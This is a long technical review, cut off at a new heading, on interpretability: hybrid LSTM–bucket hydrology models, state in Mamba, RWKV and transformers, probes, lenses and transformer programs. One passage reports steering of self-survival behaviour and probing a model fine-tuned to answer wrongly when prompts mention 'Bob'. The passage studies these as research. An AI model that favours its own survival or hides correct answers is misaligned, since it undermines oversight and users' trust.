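To test whether the physical equations contributed to the hybrid's accuracy, the researchers replaced them with worse ones. One replacement was a single bucket. The other, called "NonSense", sent all the water through the buckets in an implausible order. Rain entered the groundwater store first, then the medium-speed store, then the soil, which released it to the river. The table gives median efficiencies and the correlation between each model's soil store and ERA5-Land soil moisture. The LSTM has no soil store, so its correlation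 comes from the probes of Lees and colleagues.

| Physical part | Efficiency with constant parameters | Efficiency when an LSTM steers | Soil-moisture correlation when an LSTM steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, LSTM only | – | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Five buckets | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Nonsensical order | 0.51 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Without an LSTM, the plausible five-bucket model is much better than the other two. When an LSTM controls the models, the single bucket does slightly better than the five-bucket model, and the nonsensical model beats the five-bucket model without an LSTM in 60% of catchments. Results were similar in 60 catchments with little human influence on the flow, where the hybrids scored 0.87 with five buckets, 0.88 with a single bucket and 0.82 with the nonsensical structure. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues therefore advise against using the accuracy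 of such hybrids to decide which physical structure is right.

### How the LSTM makes up for a wrong structure

The single bucket shows how this is possible. The LSTM may set k anywhere from 1 to 500 days, so a bucket that holds 60 mm can release anything from 0.12 to 60 mm. The LSTM can set k to 20 if the river should carry 3 mm, or to 5 if it should carry 12 mm. It receives the same weather data as the bucket, so it can estimate how much water the bucket holds and choose k to match.

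The bucket has no separate store for snow. If snow falls in winter and melts in April, the LSTM has to keep track of it in its own state, raising k in winter to hold the water back and lowering k in spring to release it. The bucket still ensures that no more water leaves the model than has entered it, but the LSTM's free state controls the timing, bypassing the named store. In the published discussion of an earlier version with 60 catchments, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues say that their single-bucket hybrid "behaves as a LSTM variant" and adds no information about the hydrological system.

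The five-bucket model also leaves room for compensation. The rule for its soil store is

water passed on = incoming water × (S / Smax)^β

where S is the water in the soil, and Smax and β are parameters. With S = 100 mm, Smax = 200 mm and β = 2, a quarter of the incoming water passes on. If the LSTM lowers Smax to 125 mm, the share rises to 64%, although the soil is no wetter.

Some changes of this kind make physical sense. In one catchment, the LSTM raised both parameters in dry seasons and lowered them in wet ones, which reduces the flow when water is scarce. In another, most parameters changed rapidly from day to day, and steering improved the forecast much more than in the first, from an efficiency of 0.73 to 0.90. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues infer that the rapid changes make up for processes that the buckets leave out.

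### Soil moisture without soil-moisture data

Acuña Espinoza and colleagues still see one advantage in the hybrid. Its soil store estimates soil moisture without any training on soil moisture, whereas a probe needs examples of the quantity it should recover. The hybrid's store had a median correlation of 0.96 with the store in the stand-alone model, which has no LSTM, and both had a median correlation of 0.86 with ERA5-Land soil moisture. The LSTM therefore improved the flow forecasts without making the soil store a worse match for soil moisture.

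The researchers acknowledge that this advantage is small, because a linear probe needs few examples and recovers soil moisture slightly better. The correlation is also a weak test of whether the store matches its name. Even the nonsensical model reached a correlation of 0.85, since rain and evaporation largely determine soil moisture and also drive the model's stores. The researchers rescaled both series from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so the correlation tests whether the store rises and falls at the right times, but not whether it holds the right amount of water.

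A more informative test would be to overwrite the soil store with an independent estimate, as in the theory section, and check the flow forecasts that follow. If the forecasts got worse, the LSTM might be relying on errors in the soil store, or the independent estimate might be poor. Field measurements in a well-studied catchment would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Measuring how hard the steering network works

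Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, proposed a way to detect this kind of compensation. If the physical model is right, constant parameters are enough and the LSTM's state hardly needs to move. If the model is wrong, the state has to vary to correct it. They measure this variation by its differential entropy, which for a quantity x with probability density p is

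H = −∫ p(x) ln p(x) dx

The entropy of a number spread evenly over an interval of width w is ln w. This is 0 for a width of 1 and −2.3 for a width of 0.1, so more negative values mean less variation. An LSTM's state has many components, and Álvarez Chaves and colleagues estimate the joint entropy of these components from the distances between each day's state and its nearest neighbours on other days.

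They first tried the measure on artificial rivers whose true model they knew. A single bucket generated the flow according to outflow = S^β / k, with β = 1.2, k = 24 and evaporation multiplied by 0.8. They then trained LSTMs to steer this model and several wrong ones. All the hybrids predicted the flow almost perfectly, so they could not be distinguished by accuracy.

When the LSTM set the parameters of the true model, it kept them nearly constant at the correct values, and the state had the lowest entropy. When it set the parameters of a bucket model without the exponent β, it raised k during low flow and lowered it during high flow, and the entropy was higher. When the researchers gave the true model an unnecessary extra parameter, the LSTM set that parameter to zero and recovered the others. This last result is encouraging because it shows that the LSTM does not always use flexibility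 it doesn't need.

The baseline is an LSTM without buckets. Physical equations should have made the LSTM's task easier if they lower the entropy relative to this baseline, and harder if they raise it.

### What the entropy test found on British rivers

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues then retrained the LSTM and the three hybrids on 671 British catchments. The LSTM without buckets had the lowest entropy in 91% of them, and the five-bucket hybrid in only 8 catchments. The median entropy was −151 nats for the LSTM, −128 for the nonsensical hybrid, −113 for the five-bucket hybrid and −111 for the single bucket. The physical equations therefore seem to have made the LSTM's task harder in most places, and the most plausible equations did not help more than the nonsensical ones.

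They examined one catchment, number 73014, in detail. All three hybrids forecast its flow about equally well, but the nonsensical one had the lowest entropy because of how its soil store's capacity, Smax, behaved. Smax was 399 mm in the nonsensical model with constant parameters, but in the hybrid it averaged 84 mm and closely followed the amount of water in the store, S. When S/Smax is close to 1, almost all incoming water passes straight through, so the store keeps its name and equation but no longer delays the water.

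The amount of water in the groundwater store also stayed almost constant. With these changes, the LSTM turned the nonsensical model's chain of three stores into roughly a single store with a short delay, which is a reasonable model of a small river.

The five-bucket hybrid also changed, with the LSTM hardly using the slow store and sending most of the water along the fast route. The forecasts didn't reveal this, because the hybrid's predicted flow was much like that of the stand-alone bucket model, which already worked well in this catchment. In the conference abstract *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026) describe such overwriting as "silent" and recommend inspecting a hybrid's internal behaviour before calling it interpretable.

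Limiting the LSTM to a single parameter did not solve the problem. When it could change only β in the five-bucket model, the forecasts were slightly better than with constant parameters but worse than with all eight varying. The entropy was higher than in the full hybrid. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM having to correct the entire model through one parameter.

In a different kind of hybrid, a bucket model with constant parameters runs first, and its stores and predicted flow become extra inputs to an LSTM. Here the nonsensical model lowered the LSTM's entropy in almost 80% of catchments, but the plausible model generally did not. An input can therefore make the LSTM's task easier without being physically correct.

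### Objections to the entropy test

In comments published alongside the paper by Álvarez Chaves and colleagues, a referee argued that low entropy does not necessarily mean the physics is right. Many combinations of parameters can produce the same flow, and the LSTM may have found a convenient one. The researchers agree that entropy alone is not enough, so they also inspect the parameters. However, they did so closely for only one real catchment, and doing it for hundreds would take a lot of work.

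The same referee asked whether the results depend on the design of the LSTM, such as its number of units. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues used 64 units in every network to make the comparison fair, but differential entropy also depends on the scale of the values. The entropy gap between the LSTM and the nonsensical hybrid is 23 nats, or 0.36 per component. Shrinking every component by 30% would lower the entropy by the same amount. A network could produce the same output with smaller state values and larger output weights, so a gap of this size does not necessarily mean one network does less work. The changes in the parameters are more direct evidence that the LSTM overrides the physical model.

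### Networks that conserve water

Unlike LSTMs, bucket models also cannot create or destroy water, which might explain why they forecast less accurately. If 1,000 mm of rain fell in a year but the data show only 800 mm, and the river carried 850 mm, a model that conserves water cannot produce the correct total. An LSTM can learn to add the missing water. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suspect errors of this kind in the 44 catchments where their hybrid failed, because 37 of those catchments were also among the worst for the stand-alone bucket model.

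A mass-conserving LSTM offers a way to test this explanation without a full physical model. Its cells hold amounts of water, and its gates divide water instead of multiplying values freely. Suppose two cells hold 30 and 10 mm, and 8 mm of rain arrives. The input gate divides the rain into shares that sum to 1, say ¾ and ¼, so the cells now hold 36 and 12 mm. If the output gate releases 10% of the first and 50% of the second, 3.6 + 6 = 9.6 mm leaves and 38.4 mm remains, so the total is still 48 mm. The full design can also move water between cells, and it treats some of the outflow as evaporation.

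Under this hard constraint, every component is measured in millimetres of water but isn't tied to a named variable. One cell may hold snow, groundwater or a mixture, and a researcher still needs a probe to find out which.

In *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modeling the rainfall-runoff process*, Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested the explanation with mass-conserving networks. They found that enforcing conservation appears to reduce accuracy, and that networks without the constraint learn to correct errors in the data. But this accounted for only a small part of the gap between deep learning and bucket models. The single-bucket hybrid is consistent with this result, since it also conserves water and its median efficiency was only 0.01 below that of the free LSTM. Most of the stand-alone bucket models' disadvantage must therefore come from their fixed equations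 and parameters.

### Extreme floods

Physical constraints might matter more in conditions missing from the training data, such as a record flood. Frame and colleagues tested this in 2022 by comparing an LSTM and a mass-conserving LSTM with two physical models. According to Acuña Espinoza and colleagues, the data-driven models predicted peak flows better under almost all conditions. They remained relatively accurate even when the training period contained no extreme events.

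Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues ran a similar test on a hybrid model in *Analyzing the generalization capabilities of a hybrid hydrological model* (2025). The hybrid performed about as well as the LSTM in most cases, but had slightly lower errors in the most extreme ones and could produce higher peak flows.

The LSTM's equations suggest a reason for the higher peaks. Each component of its output vector h lies between −1 and 1, and the forecast is a weighted sum of these components plus a constant. With weights of 2, −3 and 1 and a constant of 4, for example, the forecast cannot exceed 2 + 3 + 1 + 4 = 10, however much rain falls. A bucket has no such ceiling, because its outflow grows with the water in it. The reported improvement in accuracy was slight, but a median efficiency over ordinary days would hardly show this advantage of the physical equations.

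### The case for physical constraints

In *Differentiable, Learnable, Regionalized Process-Based Models* (2022), Dapeng Feng, Chaopeng Shen and colleagues built the kind of hybrid that these experiments cast doubt on, using an LSTM to set the parameters of a bucket model for American rivers. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues report that its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the best purely data-driven models, and that its estimates of evaporation and groundwater flow agreed with independent data. Later versions worked on rivers without flow records and on a global scale.

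Supporters value these extra outputs for their own sake. A water manager may need to know whether a river is low because of dry soil or a lack of snow, which a flow forecast alone does not show. The referee of the entropy paper similarly argued that many researchers would want physical constraints even if they did not improve flow forecasts, because the constraints make the processes inside a model easier to study.

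This is a good reason to build such models only if the stores represent the quantities they are named after. The agreement with independent data is encouraging, but the nonsensical model's soil-moisture score shows that a wrong structure can achieve it too. Feng and colleagues warned that daily changes to the parameters could make a hybrid behave more like an LSTM than a physical model.

Their design partly addresses this problem. They ran 16 copies of the bucket model for each catchment and held constant the parameters that control how fast the stores drain. The extra copies supplied much of the flexibility that would otherwise have come from changing parameters daily. A version in which the LSTM set all parameters once per catchment was only slightly less accurate than the version with changing parameters.

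Acuña Espinoza and colleagues doubt that adding buckets solves the problem, because a physical model with enough of them becomes similar to an LSTM, whose cells already work like buckets. The important difference is that an LSTM's gates change with the weather and the rest of the state, while a traditional bucket's parameters stay constant. Constant parameters therefore protect a bucket's meaning better than a physical name does. A soil bucket with a constant capacity can still model the soil poorly, but a network cannot shrink it from one day to the next to correct a forecast.

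## What can be read from the state of large sequence models

The LSTM that Lees and colleagues probed for soil moisture passes 128 numbers from one day to the next. Large language models carry millions of numbers, and what counts as their state depends on the architecture. Mamba and RWKV are recurrent networks, so they have a hidden state in the ordinary sense. A transformer instead keeps a record of the text that grows with every word.

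### Where each architecture keeps its memory

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each one through a stack of layers. A Mamba layer has several thousand channels, each with a state of 16 numbers that follows the rule

hₜ = aₜ × hₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ

Here x is the channel's input, and multiplication is componentwise. The layer computes a and b from its current input, so a works like the forget gate of an LSTM and b like its input gate. For a given input the update is linear, as in the input-switched affine networks of Foerster and colleagues. In those networks, a prediction can be split exactly into contributions from earlier symbols. That split does not extend to the whole model here, because each layer's input depends nonlinearly on the states of the layers below. RWKV version 5 uses a similar update, with a set of matrices as its state.

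A transformer layer stores two vectors for every token, a key and a value, in the key-value cache. To process a new token, the layer computes a third vector, the query, and compares it with every stored key. It then averages the values, giving the most weight to those whose keys match the query best.

The published configurations of these models determine how many numbers each one carries:

| Model | Calculation | Numbers carried |
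|---|---|---|
| LSTM with 64 units | 2 vectors × 64 | 128 |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion parameters | 64 layers × 5,120 channels × 16 | 5.2 million |
| RWKV-v5, 7 billion parameters | 32 layers × 64 matrices × 64 × 64 | 8.4 million |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters, after 8,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens × 32 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 | 524 million |

The counts for Mamba and RWKV leave out small buffers of recent inputs. After 80 tokens, Llama's cache is as large as Mamba's state, and after 8,000 tokens it is 100 times as large. Mamba's state stays the same size, so it has to compress or discard more as the text gets longer.

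### The transformer as a recurrent network with a growing state

Katharopoulos and colleagues (2020) showed in *Transformers are RNNs* that a modified attention layer needs only a fixed-size state. Suppose the weight of each stored value is proportional to the product of the query q with its key k. (The full method first transforms both vectors, which this example leaves out.) The layer can then add up keys and values as it goes:

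Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜ

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + kₜ

output = (qₜ · Sₜ) / (qₜ · zₜ)

Let the key (1, 0) store the value 5 and the key (0, 1) store 8. Then S is (5, 8), z is (1, 1), and the query (0, 1) returns 8. If a third key, (0.6, 0.8), stores 10, S becomes (11, 16) and z becomes (1.6, 1.8). The same query now returns 16/1.8, or about 8.9, because the third key overlaps with the query.

Ordinary attention uses the exponential of each product, which can favour the best match much more strongly. If the layer first multiplies the products by 20, the query returns 8.04. No sum of fixed size reproduces the exponential exactly for every query, so an ordinary transformer has to keep all its keys and values.

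Oren and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*, describe the transformer as a recurrent network whose state, the key-value cache, gains one entry per token. This view led them to save memory by capping the size of the cache and, whenever it was full, dropping the entry that received the least attention. In some cases the model performed almost as well with an eighth of the cache.

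Describing a transformer's cache as a recurrent state is less useful for interpretation. Most methods for reading a recurrent state study how it changes, but old entries in a cache never change. The cache also grows at every step, so it has no fixed points. A transformer doesn't need to store a running total, since later layers can recompute one from the stored tokens.

This recomputation takes place in the residual stream, a vector that each layer in turn reads and adds to. Researchers usually probe and change this vector rather than the cache. The residual stream isn't strictly a hidden state, because it starts afresh at every token, and later tokens can access it only through the keys and values that the layers computed from it.

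### Steering, lenses and probes in Mamba and RWKV

Interpretability research still concentrates on transformers, as *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2025) tested three transformer interpretability tools on recurrent language models in *Do Transformer Interpretability Methods Transfer to RNNs?*

The first tool, steering, intervenes on the residual stream to try to change a model's behaviour. Researchers recorded the residual stream on examples of a behaviour, such as answers that favour the model's own survival, and on examples of the opposite. They then added a multiple of the average difference to the residual stream on new prompts. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, this changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a transformer of similar size. Steering barely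 changed some behaviours, such as sycophancy, in either model. It affected RWKV-v5 less than Llama 2, but more consistently.

Paulo and colleagues also applied the method to the recurrent state. They subtracted RWKV's state after "Write in English" from its state after "Use French" and added half the difference once, just before the model's reply to a request for a story about dogs. The model wrote the story in French. Steering both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than steering either alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects, possibly because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

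The second tool, the tuned lens, reads the model's activations without changing them. It uses a small linear map, trained for each layer, to predict the next token from that layer's residual stream. These predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The third test measured whether a probe can recover a correct answer that the model doesn't give. The researchers fine-tuned Mamba to answer incorrectly when the prompt mentioned "Bob" and correctly when it mentioned "Alice". They trained linear probes on easy questions with Alice and applied them to hard questions with Bob. The score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

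| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Probe: difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Detecting Bob's cases as unusual, from the logistic-regression probes | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The tools for transformers therefore mostly also work on these models, but all except state steering operate on the residual stream, which both kinds of model have. They provide little evidence about whether the recurrent state itself is readable.

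Work on facts in Mamba is similarly limited because it concerns knowledge that training stored in the weights, whereas the state holds what the model has picked up from the current text. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) copied activations from one prompt into another, one place at a time, to find which copies changed the fact the model recalled. Copying activations in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, as it does in transformers. The researchers could also insert new facts by editing the weights in those layers.

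*On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (2026) examines the state directly, in Mamba models trained to recall pairs of symbols from earlier in their input. A plot of the raw state shows no clear pattern, but projecting the state onto the vocabulary gives a table, with a row and a column for each symbol, that closely matches the pairs in the input. The state was readable once expressed in the right axes, like the memory slots that Karuvally and colleagues found in an Elman network.

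### Two kinds of memory in hybrid models

Many recent language models combine attention layers with recurrent layers. Qwen3.5, for example, has one attention layer for every three recurrent layers. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that hybrids with relatively few attention layers often match or outperform pure transformers. Hybrids also let researchers compare an attention cache with a recurrent state in the same model.

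In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) had two hybrid models read a context, erased either the cache or the recurrent state, and then had the models read a question. The table gives accuracy as a share of the intact model's.

| Task | Cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|
| Look up an item in a dictionary or list | 64–98% | 0% |
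| Answer in the language the context asks for | about 1% | 70–80% |

With only the cache, the model could name the requested language, French, when asked, but it still answered other questions in English. With only the recurrent state, the model tended to accept wrongly that "sleep" had been in a list containing "bed", "pillow" and "dream". The state had kept the theme of the list but not the exact words.

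Erasing one memory puts the model in a condition that never occurred in training, which could explain some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. Each context had its own dictionary and language instruction. In at least 99% of cases, the answer's content came from the context that supplied the cache, and its language came from the one that supplied the state.

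But the recurrent state also helps the model look things up. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave Qwen3.5-9B a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel", and asked for the value of one key. They ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, stopped before the last token, and copied the recurrent state of three neighbouring layers from the first prompt to the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 99% of cases. The state therefore contained the key to look up, and a later attention layer found its value.

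This is compatible with the erasure experiment, in which the model read the question after the erasure and could work out the key again. *The Key Handoff* (2026) finds the same arrangement in four hybrids by moving states between prompts. It also finds that a recurrent layer after the last attention layer can sometimes retrieve an item from its own memory, so the roles of the two layer types aren't strictly separate.

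Removing components can mislead here. When Zeng and colleagues removed the output of the same three layers, accuracy stayed at 100% because later layers made up for the loss. In the 27-billion-parameter version, no single group of layers redirected the answer when its output was copied, but copying the outputs of several groups together redirected it 98% of the time. A label for one group of layers in a small model may therefore not apply to larger versions of that model.

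These layers can still function similarly across architectures. The researchers replaced two groups of layers in another hybrid, Granite 4.0 (7 billion parameters), with Qwen's group, using linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with zero when they removed Granite's layers and 14% when they replaced them with a simple linear map. The reverse replacement was much less successful, with 46% accuracy compared with 75% for the intact model.

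### How well large models can track a changing state

A component can't hold a quantity that the model can't track. The main task in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) is to report the final order of a row of five objects after a sequence of inputs, each of which rearranges the row. Merrill and colleagues proved, assuming a standard conjecture in complexity theory, that no Mamba-like model with a fixed number of layers can do this for sequences of every length. Transformers that answer without writing out intermediate steps have the same limit, but a simple nonlinear recurrent network with one layer does not.

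The order of the moves matters in this task. Starting from ABC, swapping the first two objects and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. A Mamba layer only multiplies its old content by successive values of a, and multiplying by 0.5 and 0.9 gives the same result in either order. The layer can therefore make old content fade but can't rearrange it. Adding layers helps, but longer inputs required more layers in the experiments of Merrill and colleagues.

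*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi et al., 2024) offered a partial solution, which is to allow negative values of a. This solves the simpler task of reporting whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. One component can do this if it is multiplied by a = −1 for each 1 and by a = 1 for each 0. Starting from 1, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1 give −1, −1, 1 and −1, and a negative value means odd. Mamba keeps a between 0 and 1, so its components cannot flip sign like this. Rearranging objects also requires an update that mixes components.

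*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts such tasks into levels by their algebraic structure. At the easiest level, the model writes each variable only once. The next level, which includes the three-zeros task, allows overwriting with fixed values. Tracking whether a count is odd or even belongs to a harder level, and rearranging five objects to the hardest. Hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrence, may solve a wider range of problems than either part alone, according to a result by Merrill and colleagues cited in *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026).

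A transformer with enough layers can still track rearrangements over a limited length. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) studied how by probing activations and copying them between inputs. They found two mechanisms. In the first, the model combines neighbouring moves in parallel. One layer can merge eight moves into four pairs, the next can merge these into two groups of four, and a third can combine those into the overall rearrangement.

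In the second mechanism, the model first computes whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects. It then uses the parallel method to find the correct order among the remaining 60. Models with the first mechanism tended to learn faster and perform better on new inputs.

In both cases, the middle layers hold the combined effect of short runs of moves, and the model doesn't update a stored arrangement move by move. A researcher who looks in those layers for the current order of the objects may therefore not find it, even in a model that always answers correctly. Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms to follow situations described in ordinary text.

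### Belief states in the residual stream

Transformers can also hold something like a recurrent state without passing it from step to step. Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, trained a small transformer on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. At each step, the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. It then emits the letter matching its state (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.85, or each of the other two letters with probability 0.075.

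An observer who sees only the letters can calculate a probability for each hidden state. This list of probabilities is called a belief state. With no information, it is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). After an A, it becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075).

Suppose the next letter is B. Before seeing it, the observer accounts for a possible move, so the belief becomes (0.7725, 0.11375, 0.11375). The observer then multiplies each number by the corresponding state's chance of emitting B, which is 0.075, 0.85 or 0.075, and rescales the results to sum to 1. The new belief is (0.36, 0.59, 0.05). If the letter had been a second A instead, the belief would have been (0.97, 0.01, 0.01), rounded.

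Three probabilities that sum to 1 define a point in a triangle. Plotting the beliefs after every possible sequence produces a fractal, in which small copies of the pattern appear inside larger ones. This gave the researchers a detailed prediction to test. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, an earlier post on the same work, describes the method:

1. Train a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers to predict the next letter.
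2. Save the residual stream at the last layer for many sequences, and calculate the correct belief state for each.
3. Fit a linear map from the 64 numbers to the three probabilities, and plot its outputs in the triangle.

The plot closely resembled the predicted fractal and became sharper during training. As a control, the researchers shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs. The linear map then sent every input to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting method.

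The result is less surprising than it looks because, for this process, the probabilities of the next letter are a reversible linear function of the belief state. A model that predicts the next letter perfectly must therefore have the information needed to recover the belief. A stronger test uses processes in which different beliefs give the same prediction for the next letter but different predictions for later ones. The post reports that in such cases the fractal was spread over earlier layers instead of appearing in the last one, which suggests that the model retained distinctions it would need later.

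The researchers used a linear probe and did not intervene on the model. They note that they tested whether the belief states were present, but not whether the model moves between them by the correct update rule.

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes how a transformer builds the belief without a recurrent update. The attention layer adds up a vector for each of the three letters over the whole sequence, giving older letters less weight. This sum also forms a fractal, but a different one from the true belief states. The correct shape appears only in the final layer's output. The transformer therefore recalculates its belief from the stored letters at every position, whereas a recurrent network would update its previous belief.

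### A workspace of words the model could say

Real text has no known hidden process to compare a model with. Gurnee and colleagues instead took their labels from the model's own vocabulary in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They studied Claude models at Anthropic, which makes them.

The Jacobian lens measures how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects the final layer, at the same token and at later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Combining this average with the model's output weights gives a direction for every token in the vocabulary. On average across many contexts, moving the residual stream along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely to say "spider" at some point.

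About 25 of these directions are typically active at once in the middle layers. The J-space is the part of the residual stream that such small sets of directions can describe. It accounts for less than 10% of the variation in the residual stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside it.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the labels with interventions. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken intermediate step, similar replacements produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

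They then tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the residual stream. For 90 prompts, they found each intermediate concept with a separate probe and split the probe's direction into two parts. Swapping the part inside the J-space worked 61% of the time, although it made up only about 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping the much larger remainder worked 28% of the time, and only 6% when they also kept the change from spreading into the J-space in later layers.

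Even an accurate label can be irrelevant to what the model is doing. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and tested it on two tasks. "Spanish" was readable in the J-space during both, but replacing it with "French" affected only one. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

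In another test, the model continued a text with lines of about 46 characters and broke its own lines at the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the model was asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and changing them changed the answer. The model used the line length in both tasks, but only in the second was it in a form the lens could decode.

### What the Jacobian lens can miss

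Because the lens averages over prompts, it can miss directions whose effects vary with context. Suppose a direction raises a word's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The effect is strong in every context but averages to zero, so the lens misses it. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) show that the lens favours directions whose effects are large, steady across later tokens, and consistent across contexts. They confirmed this on small transformers trained on a hidden Markov process, where changing how quickly a hidden state faded or rotated changed the lens's response as predicted.

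They also prove that a direction chosen this way can account for any share of the variation. The J-space can therefore be important despite its small share, but that share isn't evidence that only a small part of the residual stream matters. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) interpret the lens as a forecast of a few concepts that the model is likely to express soon.

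Tests on other models have had mixed results. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) used the lens on Minerva-7B to look for answers that were present inside the model but missing from its output. The lens found 25 cases, and the older method of applying the output weights directly to the middle layers found 21. The advantage is small, and the paper reports that the automatic verdict from its intervention step is unreliable.

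*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tested three smaller models, two of which run the same layers repeatedly, and measured a capacity of 0.7 to 2.4 words, compared with about 25 in the original study. It attributes these low figures to what the lens can detect rather than to the models' memory, because the lens cannot distinguish an absent concept from one that the model holds but isn't currently using.

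## Large models built to keep their state readable

The probes and lenses in the previous section work on models whose state was not designed to be readable. To make the internal vectors easier to read, other researchers have changed how a language model is built or trained. Designs that constrain the whole model have stayed very small, while those with billions of parameters name only part of the model and leave the rest free.

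### Transformers that convert into Python programs

The strictest design comes from Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*. They divide the residual stream into slots, each holding one variable with a short list of possible values. Two slots hold the token and its position, and every attention head adds another:

1. The head reads one variable at the current position and looks up, in a table it has learned, which value to search for.
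2. It finds the nearest position where a chosen variable has that value.
3. It copies one variable from there into a new slot, which no later layer can overwrite.

Friedman and colleagues trained a model with only two heads to read a sequence such as "a1b2b2a" and give the number that followed the final letter when it last appeared, which here is 1. In the method the model learned, one head copies the previous token into a new slot at each position, so the slot at the 1 holds "a". At the final "a", the other head finds the position whose slot holds "a" and copies the 1 from it. The model made no errors on the test set.

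Larger versions add heads that count matching positions and feedforward layers that act as lookup tables. Early in training, each head uses a weighted mixture of the available variables. Training gradually concentrates each mixture's weight on one variable, and a converter then writes the finished model as Python code.

This strictly limits everything that passes between layers. A variable with eight values holds at most 3 bits, and no unconstrained component can carry information around the variables. But apart from the token and position, the variables' names only identify where they are computed, such as "output of head 3 in layer 0". A person still has to work out what each one means, as with the numbered centroids in the section on known states.

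On short inputs, the programs got over 99% of tokens right in five of seven algorithmic tasks. Ordinary transformers did better on most tasks, and the gap grew to more than 50 percentage points with longer inputs and larger vocabularies. The programs did well on one task with real text, finding names of people, places and organisations in news sentences of up to 32 words. A program with two layers of eight heads had an F1 score of 76, compared with 71 for a small ordinary transformer. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame the training method for the failures, because for many tasks they could write by hand a perfect program that training did not find.

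### An audit of the programs

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 2,160 models of this kind and counted how often the whole answer was right, rather than how often each token was. The table gives their best result for four tasks before any changes to the training data.

| Task | Tokens right (%) | Whole answers right (%) |
|---|---|---|
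| Sort the symbols | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Add two numbers, with hints about digit positions | 91.5 | 39.7 |
| Rank the symbols by frequency | 82.9 | 16.5 |
| Add two numbers | 75.1 | 2.7 |

One program had to state how often each symbol occurred in the input. It was right on every test example, but an automatic search found that it answered "six" for an input of seven 4s. Its code showed that it counted seven correctly, but "seven" was missing from its list of outputs because no training example had needed that answer. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and retrained five models, and all five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs. Readable code was useful here because a test score alone would not have suggested the repair.

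The audit also measured how much accuracy a model loses when its state is made discrete. One addition model got 90.5% of whole answers right while its choices were still mixtures, but only 14.2% after the researchers converted it into a program. The mixtures had carried information that the discrete variables could not, as was also the case with Wang and colleagues' centroids on handwritten digits.

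Readable code can also be too long to understand. The frequency-ranking programs had 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines of Python. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the correct ranking is 4, 3, 1, but one program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second 4 to the program's count of 4s, even though that count was correct. Without it, 3 scored 15.9 and 4 scored 15.8, but the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.6 and the score for 4 by only 1.4. They could explain individual errors this way, but not how the program ranks symbols in general.

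### Codebooks

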